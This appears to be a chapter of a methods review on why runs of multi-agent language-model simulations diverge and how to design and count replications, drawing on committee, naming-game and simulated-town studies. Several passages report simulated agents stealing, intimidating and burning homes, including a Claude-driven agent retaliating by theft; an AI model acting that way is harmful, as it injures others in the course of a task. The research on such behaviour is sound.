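Seeds are just as useful for making runs differ on purpose. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, adapted Smallville to study hostility between two groups of agents. They ran each of their four main conditions ten times, with a new model seed and a new random division into groups each time. They did this because the agents keep deciding where to go and what to say, and each decision shapes later ones, so chance differences compound. The 40 runs contained 527,387 actions, or about 13,000 per run, so these differences had many opportunities to compound.

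### Committees that drift apart

Whether these initial differences matter depends on whether they persist or fade. A town might end up with the same laws whatever its agents said on the first morning.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested this with committees of five agents. Each committee spent 20 rounds discussing a policy question with three options and then gave a recommendation. The study used 12 such scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and the last 15 arguments. It then replied with its own argument and its preferences across the three options, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

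The average of the five agents' preferences gives the committee's position in that round. To see whether runs were drifting apart, the researchers took all pairs of runs and averaged the distance between their positions:

D(t) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖

Here R is the number of runs, p̄ᵢ(t) is the position of run i in round t, and the sum includes each pair of runs once. If one committee is at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another is at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance between them is about 0.14. The target was 20 runs per condition, which gives 190 pairs but only 20 independent observations.

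If D(t) grows by the same percentage every round, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The researchers fitted such a line to rounds 3 to 20 and called its slope λ. A positive λ means the runs were separating, and a negative one would mean they were coming together.

They first used commercial models at temperature 0 and repeated each committee with identical prompts. For one health scenario, they report the slope for four kinds of committee. The last two columns follow from the slope, taking natural logarithms.

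| Committee | λ | Growth in distance per round | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 2.2% | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 5.6% | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 9.9% | 5.0 times |
| Several models, with roles | 0.0519 | 5.3% | 2.4 times |

Identical runs diverged even for the most stable of these committees. Giving the agents roles, such as chair or advocate for welfare, increased the divergence when they all used one model but reduced it when they used several. Across all 12 scenarios, committees with one model and no roles usually had the lowest slopes.

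The slopes measure how fast runs separate, but not how far apart they already were in round 3. Preferences can only differ so much, so runs that are already far apart can't separate much further. The mixed committees used models from four companies, so their higher slope might come from one especially erratic model or server and have little to do with variety itself.

### The deterministic test

Because commercial servers introduce variation of their own, runs on them cannot show whether the committees would be stable without it. Shimao and colleagues therefore built a second version with no randomness. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single graphics processor, always took the most likely token and fixed every seed. When they repeated a committee with an identical setup, the entire 20-round discussion came out the same.

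Next, the researchers changed only the scenario text. Each scenario had 20 versions: the original, ten rewordings and nine formatting changes. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. The committees still diverged over the rounds in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and often ended with a different recommendation.

To measure this, the researchers defined a committee's fragility as one minus the share of versions that gave the most common recommendation. A fragility of 0.6 would mean that only eight of the 20 versions gave that recommendation.

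The rewordings changed some decisions even before any discussion, when the agents judged the question once on their own. In the most fragile scenarios, discussion tended to increase this variation, although not in every setting. Exchanging arguments seems to amplify the differences that the wording creates.

Memory appears to be one reason identical runs diverge. In further runs on commercial servers, the researchers cut the number of past arguments each agent received from 15 to 3, and the slope fell in all four scenarios. Cutting it to a single argument lowered the slope in both scenarios where they tested this. An odd remark that drops out of the prompt after a few turns has less time to influence other agents. Agents in simulated towns often keep records for the whole run, which might let an early accident affect them for much longer, but nobody has shown this with the same measurements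 in a town.

### One token at a time

Rewording a scenario is a much larger disturbance than a rounding error. Two of the same researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), studied something closer to the smallest possible change in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They used a similar deterministic committee, which had to choose how to finance health care.

At each step, the researchers could read the margin, the gap between the scores of the top two tokens. They chose some positions with small margins and others with large ones. At one position at a time, they nudged the model's internal state, a long list of numbers from which it computes its scores, and let it continue as normal. They varied the nudge's direction and size and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

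The text branched in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at low-margin positions and in none of 2,560 at high-margin positions. Many of the nudges were very strong. Without the two largest sizes, the text branched in 142 of 3,840 low-margin trials (3.7%) and still in no high-margin trials. All 1,280 control trials, which used a nudge of zero, reproduced the original text.

The trials are numerous but cover only a small part of the discussion. They came from five replies, with two low-margin positions and one high-margin position in each, for a total of ten low-margin and five high-margin positions. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai caution that the trials are clustered and treat their intervals as descriptive. It is more persuasive that the low-margin positions branched more often than the high-margin position in each of the five replies, and also in all ten replies they tested from five other scenarios.

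A changed token may not affect the decision. To test this, the researchers took 15 of the low-margin branches, put the altered reply into the committee's shared record and let the discussion run to the end. All 15 discussions continued with different text, but in 11 of them the committee's preferences and decision stayed the same. In the other four, a preference or the decision changed, and three of those ended with a different final decision.

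The experiment shows how one altered token can lead, through the shared record, to a different recommendation. The result of three out of 15 does not estimate how often a stray token changes a decision, because the researchers selected the branches and created them artificially. The nudges also do not imitate the rounding errors of a real server.

Both studies concern committees, which are much simpler than towns. Five agents discuss one question and make a single decision at the end, and nobody dies or runs out of money. A town could be less stable, since a death in the first hour is permanent, or more stable if its rules pull every run towards the same result. Whether larger populations smooth out such accidents is a separate question. The researchers' λ describes what happened over 18 rounds. They don't claim to have found chaos in the mathematical sense, which would require a proof about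 how arbitrarily small differences grow in the long run.

### How much a single agent varies

Some of this instability would exist even if the agents never interacted. Bjarnason and colleagues measured it in agents working alone. They ran a test of 500 real software problems ten times on each of 12 combinations of model, temperature and supporting software, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the percentage of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

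Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the typical first difference between two attempts by one model from the 5th token to the 56th, but the scores varied at least as much as before. In one case at temperature 0, two attempts to fix a problem in Django, a framework for building websites, began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

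A spread of 2 to 6 points looks small next to the variation in CoordX World's crime counts, partly because each score is an average over 500 separate problems, which cancels out much of the luck. Results for individual problems vary far more. One model solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so for about 37% of the problems the outcome depended on the attempt.

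The agents in a simulated society are not independent, so random variation in their behavior does not average out as it does across the problems in a benchmark. One run is therefore more like a single problem than the whole benchmark, and stable benchmark scores are a poor guide to how many runs a study of societies needs.

It is also hard to tell from these results how much of a society's variance comes from interaction, because Shimao and Khern-am-nuai did not compare their committees with single agents or with agents that cannot read each other's messages. They list this comparison as future work. The best evidence for now is the study of reworded scenarios, which compared discussion with one-off judgement and suggests that interaction often adds to the instability already present.

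### Repeatable is not robust

A deterministic simulation lets a researcher replay a collapse exactly, trace it to the message that triggered it, and check whether a change in the code had any effect. It also lets other teams confirm that the published program produced the published result.

Deterministic inference does not reduce the number of runs a study needs. If someone runs a deterministic town 30 times with the same seed, all 30 runs end the same way, the standard deviation is zero, and the study still has one observation. To learn how outcomes vary, the researcher has to change something that should not matter, such as the seed or the order of turns, and run the town again. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference as a goal. That position seems too strong for research, where exact replay is valuable, but the paper is right that a single fixed answer does not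 show the range of answers a model could have given.

People assessing a safety claim usually need to know that range. An inspector who ran one of the deterministic committees 20 times would have received the same recommendation every time and might have called the system reliable. But in the most fragile scenarios, rewording a few sentences would often have changed the recommendation.

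## When a population's outcome is predictable and when it is a lottery

Small differences between runs do not always change the result. Post counts in the simulated technology forum hardly varied, while crime counts in CoordX World varied widely. The effect depends largely on whether an early accident changes the odds of later events. An urn of coloured balls illustrates how a process can settle down in every run but end somewhere different each time.

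### Pólya's urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* treats such urns as the basic building block for processes in which an event makes similar events more likely.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two black draws are just as likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. After three draws, there are four possible mixtures, each with a chance of 1/4. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition*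 (2014) notes that all possible mixtures are equally likely at every step. After 1,000 draws, there are 1,001 possible mixtures, and a share of about 5% red is as likely as one of about 50%.

Yet the share of red balls in each urn settles. If 70% of the balls are red after 1,000 draws, one more ball moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the share will very probably stay between 67% and 73% forever. Someone who watched only this urn would see a stable system and couldn't tell that the next one might settle at 20%. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because the urns don't converge on a common share. The standard deviation of the share across urns is 0.26 after ten draws and 0.29 after 1,000.

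Changing the rule changes how predictable the urn is. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* describes a variant, named after Bernard Friedman, in which each draw also adds balls of the other colour and the share of red tends to one half every time. Reinforcement is stronger than in Pólya's urn if the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. Two reds and one black then give red a chance of 4/5, and eventually only one colour is ever drawn. An urn that starts with equal numbers of each colour is equally likely to end almost entirely red or almost entirely black. A single run looks settled under all of these rules, so it isn't enough to tell which rule produced it.

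### Eight histories of one music chart

People who copy each other can produce the same effect. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) investigated why experts are so bad at predicting hits. A real market has only one history, so they built a website, now known as Music Lab, where they could observe several.

In two experiments, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided this group at random among eight "worlds". Every world started with zero downloads and kept its own counts. The first experiment showed the songs in a random arrangement. The second listed them by popularity, which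 made earlier participants' choices easier to notice.

For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in market share over all pairs of worlds. Two groups of people will differ a little even if nobody copies anyone, so for a baseline they split the participants who saw no download counts into two random groups, 1,000 times. In both experiments, the worlds with download counts differed more than these groups did, and the difference was larger in the second experiment. Seeing others' choices also made the songs' popularity more unequal.

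A song's success depended partly on its quality, which the researchers measured by its popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

A study of simulated societies can use both Music Lab's parallel worlds and its independent condition. Running the same agents without access to each other's messages would supply the comparison that the committee experiments lacked. Because Music Lab studied whole markets, its thousands of participants yielded only eight socially influenced charts per experiment.

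### The naming game

Researchers have long used the naming game to study how groups arrive at conventions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, played it with populations of 24 language-model agents. At each step the program picks two agents at random, and each names a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50. An agent's prompt contains its last five encounters, and the program shuffles the list of letters every time. The prompt never mentions a population, so agents aren't told to find a letter that everyone will use.

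Each population nevertheless agreed on one letter. With three of the four models, this took at most 15 rounds, each with as many encounters as there are agents. The winning letter varied across the 20 to 40 runs of each model, but some letters won much more often than others.

Part of this came from the preferences of individual agents. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents with empty memories overwhelmingly picked A, and the populations always settled on A. But populations could also favour a letter that their agents did not. When offered only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet populations choosing between these two letters settled on M in every run in one set of 40.

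The bias appeared once the agents had earlier encounters to remember, so testing single agents with empty memories could not have revealed it. After a match, a Llama agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. By the third encounter, the two letters were no longer equally likely. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would have produced the same percentage in both cases.

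With the letters F and J, F won only 24 of 40 runs. Forty flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The same game can therefore have a nearly certain outcome with one pair of letters and a nearly random one with another.

### Drift and selection

An agent with no preference between two labels still has to say one of them. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, built a mathematical model on this fact. Each agent holds a probability for every label. A speaker draws a label from its own probabilities, and the listener shifts towards it:

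x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

Here x stands for the listener's old probabilities, x′ for its new ones and y for the message. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the listener reacts. Suppose two agents both give "Cat" and "Dog" 50% each, α is 0.2, and the speaker says "Cat". The listener's probability for "Cat" rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so it has a 60% chance of saying "Cat" on its turn to speak. The listener treats this arbitrary draw as evidence, much as drawing a ball from the urn adds another of its colour. If the speaker could have sent its full 50/50 belief, the listener's probabilities would not have changed.

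Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a population by luck. To measure agreement, Tanaka averages the agents' probabilities for each label, squares the averages and adds them up. With two labels, the sum is 0.5 when the population is evenly split and 1 when it fully agrees. From an even start, one encounter raises it on average by

(α² / (mN²)) × (1 − 1/K)

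where N is the number of agents, K the number of labels and m the number of independent draws in each message, which Tanaka calls the communication bandwidth. Doubling the population cuts the effect of one encounter to a quarter. Sending four draws instead of one does the same, because a longer message gives a more accurate picture of what the speaker believes.

Larger populations therefore take longer to agree. If no label has an advantage, each of the K labels wins with probability 1/K, whatever the population's size. Tanaka proves this for agents that copy the last message completely (α = 1). For smaller α, the evidence that each run settles on one label comes from simulations.

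A slight bias changes the picture. Let h be a small tilt that multiplies a speaker's odds of saying one label by eʰ. With two labels and an even start, the chance that the favoured label wins is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α))

If h is 0.01, an undecided speaker says the favoured label 50.25% of the time, a bias nobody would notice by testing single agents. With α at 0.2 and one draw per message, that label wins 60% of runs in a population of 8, 73% in a population of 20 and 99% in a population of 100. Drift averages out as the population grows, while the bias consistently favours the same label. The outcome shifts from mostly luck to mostly selection at around α/(m|h|) agents, or 20 in this example. With four draws per message, the favoured label would win 98% of runs in the population of 20.

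Tanaka tested the model with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, using made-up labels and populations of 2 to 32 agents. The early push towards agreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the population size, and the number of encounters needed for agreement was roughly proportional to that square. In a separate test with the labels "Cat" and "Dog", the winner varied between runs with 8 GPT-4o agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800 agents.

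These results support the mechanism better than the exact formulas. Each data point in the tests of population size comes from only five runs, and the agreement times exclude runs that had not reached agreement by the end. The time law also does not hold for every naming game. Tanaka's model predicts that a population ten times as large needs ten times as many rounds, whereas Ashery and colleagues found that populations of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds. Their agents earned points for matching, which probably speeds up agreement.

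### When larger populations become predictable

Simulating very large populations is expensive when every choice requires a call to a language model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) instead recorded a model's probability of choosing each of two words for every memory an agent could have, then simulated populations by looking up these probabilities. This was practical because an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers checked that the results closely matched those from calling the models directly. The lookup method let them repeat each game at least 1,000 times, with four models and eleven pairs of words, many of which name social groups.

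In their results for GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", run-to-run variance shrinks as population size grows. The last column is derived from the second.

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 48% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) | about 0% |

This trend is in the direction Tanaka's theory predicts, but it is slower. If we fit the formula above to the result for three agents, it predicts 79% for ten agents and more than 99.99% for 100. The simulated populations may have become predictable more slowly because their bias depends on what the agents remember instead of staying constant.

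To explain the outcomes in large populations, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field equation, which ignores chance and follows only the fraction of agents with each possible memory:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the fraction of agents with memory k. The first term subtracts agents whose memory changes from k. The sum adds those that arrive at memory k, where Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i arrives there after meeting one with memory j. If all agents remember only the same word, the fractions stop changing, so full agreement on either word is a possible resting point. For some pairs of words, only one of these points is stable. When both are stable, the population ends at the one whose basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to it, contains the state where all memories are empty, which is how every run begins.

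A large population can therefore reliably reach one result from one starting state and a different result from another. Ashery and colleagues tested this by giving all agents memories of a single letter and then adding agents that always used the other one. When the population started on the less favoured letter, about 2% of such agents overturned the convention with one model, and with Llama 3.1 the population switched without any. Overturning the favoured letter took as many as 67% with another model.

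The population size at which results became fully predictable also varied widely, from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Size could also reverse the result. A single Llama agent tended to choose "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Large Llama populations often failed to agree on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

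Researchers can't use these figures to work out the threshold for a new study. The only way to find out whether a population of 100 agents is large enough to be predictable is to run it several times. A pilot with ten agents doesn't answer this, because it measures the variance of a smaller society that may favour a different outcome. It is best to treat population size as part of the condition and match it to the systems the study is meant to inform.

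Towns also differ from naming games in ways that could stop chance from averaging out. Agents in the naming game are interchangeable and meet at random, whereas in one CoordX World study a single agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Adding residents to a town like that might dilute such an agent's influence or give it more victims.

### Temperature is not a variance dial

Since sampling drives drift, lowering the temperature might be an easy way to make societies more predictable. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried eleven temperatures from 0.05 to 2 on three small open models. In their version of the game, each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker offers a word from its list, and the listener's model answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents discard every other word, and after a no, the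 listener adds the word to its list if it is new.

In populations of up to 150 agents, Llama took about four times as long to agree at the highest temperature as at the lowest, while Mistral took about the same time at every temperature. With 150 agents, Phi-3 was slowest at the lowest temperature. Its agents had each collected more than 30 words and still had not agreed when the simulation stopped after 175,000 encounters. Phi-3's agreement times varied so much between runs that the researchers reported medians instead of means.

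The prompt may explain part of these differences. The listener reads "Do we add w to the list?", but the program deletes the rest of the list if the answer is yes. Models may interpret this question differently, and De Nobili and colleagues did not try other wordings. Even so, their results are a good reason not to assume that lowering a model's temperature makes a society steadier.

Temperature 0 did not make conversations repeat either. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three agents talked for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no task or topic. The researchers converted every ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The agents kept using new words, but their meaning stayed close to that of the opening rounds. The researchers call this semantic collapse, and none of the 13 remedies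 they tried reliably prevented it.

At temperature 0, the average distance between runs was 0.45 for the model Phi-4 and 0.27 for GPT-4-mini. At temperature 2, it fell to 0.02 and 0.04, but the text had largely broken down into fragments. Kong and colleagues attribute the differences at temperature 0 to the names and identifiers that each run assigns to its agents, which enter the prompts and which the conversation then builds on. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with identical names, and rounding on the servers could also have contributed.

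Grouping the embeddings by similarity produced groups that matched the run a text came from much better than its place early or late in the conversation. Conversations tended to stay for long stretches in a region of their own, though these regions were not far apart. The comparisons between temperatures rest on three runs per model and setting, and some of the error bars are too narrow because they were calculated as if 60 stretches of text from those three runs were 60 independent observations. Using six runs instead of three reduced the average standard error of the distance between runs from 0.066 to 0.033.

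### Averages that describe no run

A population can reliably reach agreement even when what it agrees on is random. In the naming game with ten GPT-4o agents, every run ended in agreement, but only 72% of runs settled on "African". Tanaka's measure of agreement would be close to 1 in all of them, because it is the same whichever word the agents choose. A safety study that reported only whether agents develop shared norms could likewise find the same result in every run and miss that the norm is harmless in some and harmful in others. Researchers need to measure which outcome the agents reach as well as how strongly they agree.

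A random outcome can also look predictable when there are only a few runs. If 72% of runs go one way and 28% the other, three runs will all go the same way about 40% of the time, occasionally with the less common result.

When runs split between two very different outcomes, the distribution has two peaks, and the mean may fall where no run ends. Suppose a researcher runs a ten-agent town 20 times. Everyone survives in 12 runs, and everyone dies in the other eight. The mean is six survivors, with a standard deviation of about five. A second town that always ends with five to seven survivors could have the same mean, but it never collapses, while the first collapses in 40% of runs. Anyone deciding whether to allow such a system would want to know which town it resembles.

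The mean also hides what an intervention does. A new rule might raise average survival from six to seven by preventing some collapses, or by saving a few agents in towns that still collapse. A plot with one dot per run shows the difference. For a two-peaked outcome, the researcher can report how many runs ended in each group and the results within each group. The safest approach is to define the groups before the runs begin, for example with a cut-off like the one Hyland-Wood and colleagues used for collapse, because a boundary drawn afterwards can make an accidental gap between a few runs look like two different kinds of society.

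## Deciding what the study is to show and what counts as one observation

"Agents in our town turned to crime" could mean that this happened once, that it usually happens, or that a particular model or rule caused it. These claims need different evidence, so researchers should choose among them before designing the study. The table uses theft and arson in a ten-agent town as examples.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
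|---|---|---|
| It can happen | Agents in this town sometimes steal | One run, with logs that let others check the event |
| It happens this often | Most runs have more than ten thefts | Many runs of one condition, all reported |
| Two conditions differ | Towns with a fine have fewer thefts | Several runs of each condition, differing only in the fine |
| This is the cause | Losing credits reduces theft, not the mention of a fine in the prompt | Further conditions that change one suspected cause at a time |
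| It does not happen | Agents never burn buildings in a town with a fine | Enough runs to limit how often it could still happen |

Claims about human societies also need a comparison with data on people. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much the agents' behaviour varied. They recommend that researchers whose agents vary too little make claims only about broad group-level patterns.

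### The case for a single run

One counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens. If a developer says that its agents don't steal, a single logged theft disproves the claim, and a second run adds little. In Emergence World, an agent called Kade, driven by Claude, broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world, a Gemini-driven agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice. On day 10, Kade intimidated Flora and stole from it twice. Whatever happens in other runs, this one shows that a Claude agent can intimidate and steal in that town, and a short test of the model alone could easily have missed this.

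Some systems, such as whole lakes or rivers, are also too large to replicate easily. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, best known for criticising badly replicated experiments, also defended unreplicated ones in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984). A single trial may be the best option when researchers expect a very large effect, need only a rough estimate or would find replication very expensive. He objected to researchers using statistical tests to make such results look more rigorous than they are. In a reply twenty years later, he added that some experiments without replicated treatments do allow valid tests.

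A simulated town that takes 15 real days to run is hard to repeat many times, as is an experiment on a whole lake. A single run can be especially informative if earlier runs have shown how much the outcome normally varies. For example, if a town of ten agents lost at most one agent in each of 30 runs, and all ten die in the first run with a new model, few people would attribute the deaths to chance.

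Even so, a claim that something can happen should include the conditions that encouraged it. The Emergence World prompt tells agents to keep up their "influence" and lists punching and intimidating among the ways to do so, although it also says that physical violence is criminal. The profile of the agent Anchor recommends "physical confrontations". The violent runs therefore show what agents can do when their prompts suggest violence.

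### No rate and no cause

If a society dies out in the only run, the usual 95% interval for its true extinction rate extends from 2.5% to 100%.

A single run can't establish a cause either, because its log doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Kade's message to Flora mentioned the burned home, so retaliation is a plausible explanation. But many other things had happened by day 10, and the reason a model states is also generated text, which may not reflect the actual cause. To test this explanation, researchers could run the town repeatedly with and without the arson tool and compare how often Kade steals.

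Even when a difference replicates well, its cause can remain unclear. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of one model short briefs about a budget and let them discuss it for 30 rounds. Before and after the discussion, each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The researchers added up how far each agent's scores on five traits had moved.

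In one of the two scenarios, scores moved by an average of 1.68 points with discussion and 0.76 without it. The difference is convincing because all eight runs with discussion had larger shifts than any of the five without. But when agents wrote the same amount alone, their scores still moved by 1.45 points. Three quarters of the effect therefore appeared without any social contact, and the remaining gap of 0.23 points was small enough to be chance. Without the solo condition, conversation would have seemed to explain the whole effect.

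### Leaves in a lake

Hurlbert introduced the term pseudoreplication with an example about rotting leaves. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves decompose faster one metre below the surface of a lake than ten metres below, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A difference between the two groups of bags would show that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. The researcher has eight measurements of each spot but only one observation of each depth. Hurlbert found this kind of mistake in 27% of 176 ecological field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

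Taking more measurements makes the problem worse. In another of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher sprays half a field with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then counts beetles in both halves, which already differed slightly, with 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. With three samples from each half, a test at the 5% level wrongly detects an effect 6% of the time. With 300 samples, it does so 88% of the time. If the researcher instead assigns many small plots to the herbicide at random, the error rate stays at 5%. Logging more actions in a study with one run per condition is like taking more samples from each half of the field, because it makes a chance difference between the runs more likely to be mistaken for an effect of the condition.

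*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the practical rule that the unit of analysis is the level at which the experiment independently redraws its conditions. For a simulated society this is usually the run, but it depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that the unit can be the model when a study compares several models. Thirty runs each with Grok and Claude could show that these two models produce different towns, but they would provide only two observations for a claim that larger models produce safer towns.

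Separate runs can also depend on each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 432 runs in which groups of agents discuss their opinions and 36 solo runs, but only three seeds determine the agents' dispositions and starting views. It groups the runs into 36 combinations of model, topic and seed, but acknowledges that these combinations are not independent and that its confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

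An accident can also affect the runs of one condition and not the others. Hurlbert imagined a row of tanks, with the treated ones at one end and the untreated ones at the other, and an open bottle of formaldehyde near one end. A simulation study takes the same risk if it finishes all runs of one condition before starting the next, because a change at the model's provider can then affect only one condition. Zheng and colleagues disclose that their earlier DeepSeek runs used one model name with discussion and another without it, so that comparison may partly be between two models. Alternating the conditions is an easy way to reduce this risk.

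### How much ten agents are worth

For some outcomes, such as the share of agents that steal, ten agents do give more information than one. How much more depends on how alike agents in the same run are. Let B be the variance between runs and W the variance among agents within a run. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between runs:

ρ = B / (B + W)

If a study has k runs with m agents each, the variance of its overall average is

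B/k + W/(km) = [(B + W) / (km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket on the right is the variance the study would have if all km agents were independent. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, the factor by which the dependence inflates that variance.

Suppose a study has five runs of ten agents and an intraclass correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 50 agent records are therefore worth 50/5.5, or about nine independent observations, and the true standard error is 2.3 times as large as the one calculated from 50. Adding agents barely helps. With 100 agents per run, the 500 records would be worth 9.9 observations, and no number of agents could raise this above ten. A sixth run of ten agents would raise it to 10.9. (This assumes that larger populations behave like smaller ones, which is often untrue.)

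Zheng and colleagues estimated this correlation for their questionnaire in four sets of runs and got values from −0.08 to 0.13. Slightly negative estimates can arise by chance when the true value is near zero. At the highest estimate, eight agents in the same run gave about as much information as four independent ones. This is much less dependence than in the invented example, and less than the paper's title suggests. The large shifts in questionnaire scores show that agents changed, but they don't show that agents in the same run changed together.

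Thefts and deaths could well be more strongly correlated between agents in the same run than answers to a personality questionnaire are, because one agent's theft can leave another unable to recharge. Researchers need to estimate the correlation for their own outcome, but they can't do this from a single run, and an estimate from five runs is rough.

For comparisons between conditions, Hurlbert's simpler advice is to reduce each run to one number, such as the share of agents that stole, and compare those numbers. Adding agents to each run may make its number more precise, but the number of observations is still the number of runs.

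### Two agents and 216 violations

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct shifts towards the norms of those around it, which they call normative drift. As evidence, they compare how often each model's agents broke the rules in the world where every agent ran on that model and in the mixed world. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions among other Grok agents and 0.4% in the mixed world. The corresponding rates were 5.3% and 4.2% for Gemini, and zero and 0.04% for Claude.

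Each of these rates comes from a single run, so a confidence interval calculated from its thousands of actions would be misleading. The Grok agents in the mixed world, for example, took 2,277 actions, ten of which were violations. If the actions were independent, the 95% interval for their rate would run from about 0.2% to 0.7%, well below 4.6%. Akkil and colleagues don't calculate such an interval.

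A few agents also account for most of the violations. Flora and Mira, both driven by Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations counted in the mixed world. Blackbox committed nine of the ten violations by Grok agents. All three violations by Claude agents came from Kade's quarrel with Flora.

The comparison also confounds a change of neighbours with a change of roles. Grok drove all ten characters in its own world but only three in the mixed one, where Gemini drove Anchor, whose profile calls for conflict. In the all-Grok town of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Anchor committed 152 of 191 crimes in the baseline condition of their second study. Grok's rate may therefore have fallen in the mixed world partly because Grok no longer drove Anchor. A fairer test would compare the same three characters in both worlds, over several runs.

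With one run on each side, it is also easy to find an explanation for any result. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority" around it. Shortly afterwards, they say the Claude pair kept up its research despite a "high-violation majority", although both phrases refer to the population of the same town.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

Akkil and colleagues define collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents remaining operational before the end of the run. Three of their five worlds meet that definition. The Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds had no survivors, and the mixed world had three. In their results table, however, they describe only the Grok world as a collapse. They list the GPT-5-mini world under "dysfunction", which they define as requiring an intact population. They assigned the labels themselves by choosing the best fit, so a reader could count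 either one collapse or three.

Counts need equally firm definitions. The paper's measure of crime covers successful punches, thefts and arson, but one of the three violations counted against Kade was an intimidation. The paper also gives two figures for Flora's arsons, 28 and 56. Hyland-Wood and colleagues count intimidation as a crime, and it makes up most of the crimes they report, so crime totals from the two towns are not comparable.

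A definition fixed in advance can still measure the wrong thing. Hyland-Wood and colleagues called a town stable if it didn't collapse, held at least one vote on the last day and stayed within its permitted number of crimes. In their first study, the software blocked every crime in one town, but the town still failed the test because seven agents had run out of energy. The researchers concluded that the test measured the economy more than crime. Trying out a definition on pilot runs can reveal such problems before the main study begins.

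The length of the run can reverse a ranking. By the fourth day of Emergence World, an automated classifier had flagged 315 violations in the Grok world and 131 in the Gemini world. By the end, the totals were 414 for Grok and 1,018 for Gemini, because the Grok agents had died. Total counts therefore favor societies whose agents die early. Violations per living agent per day, reported alongside survival, are more informative.

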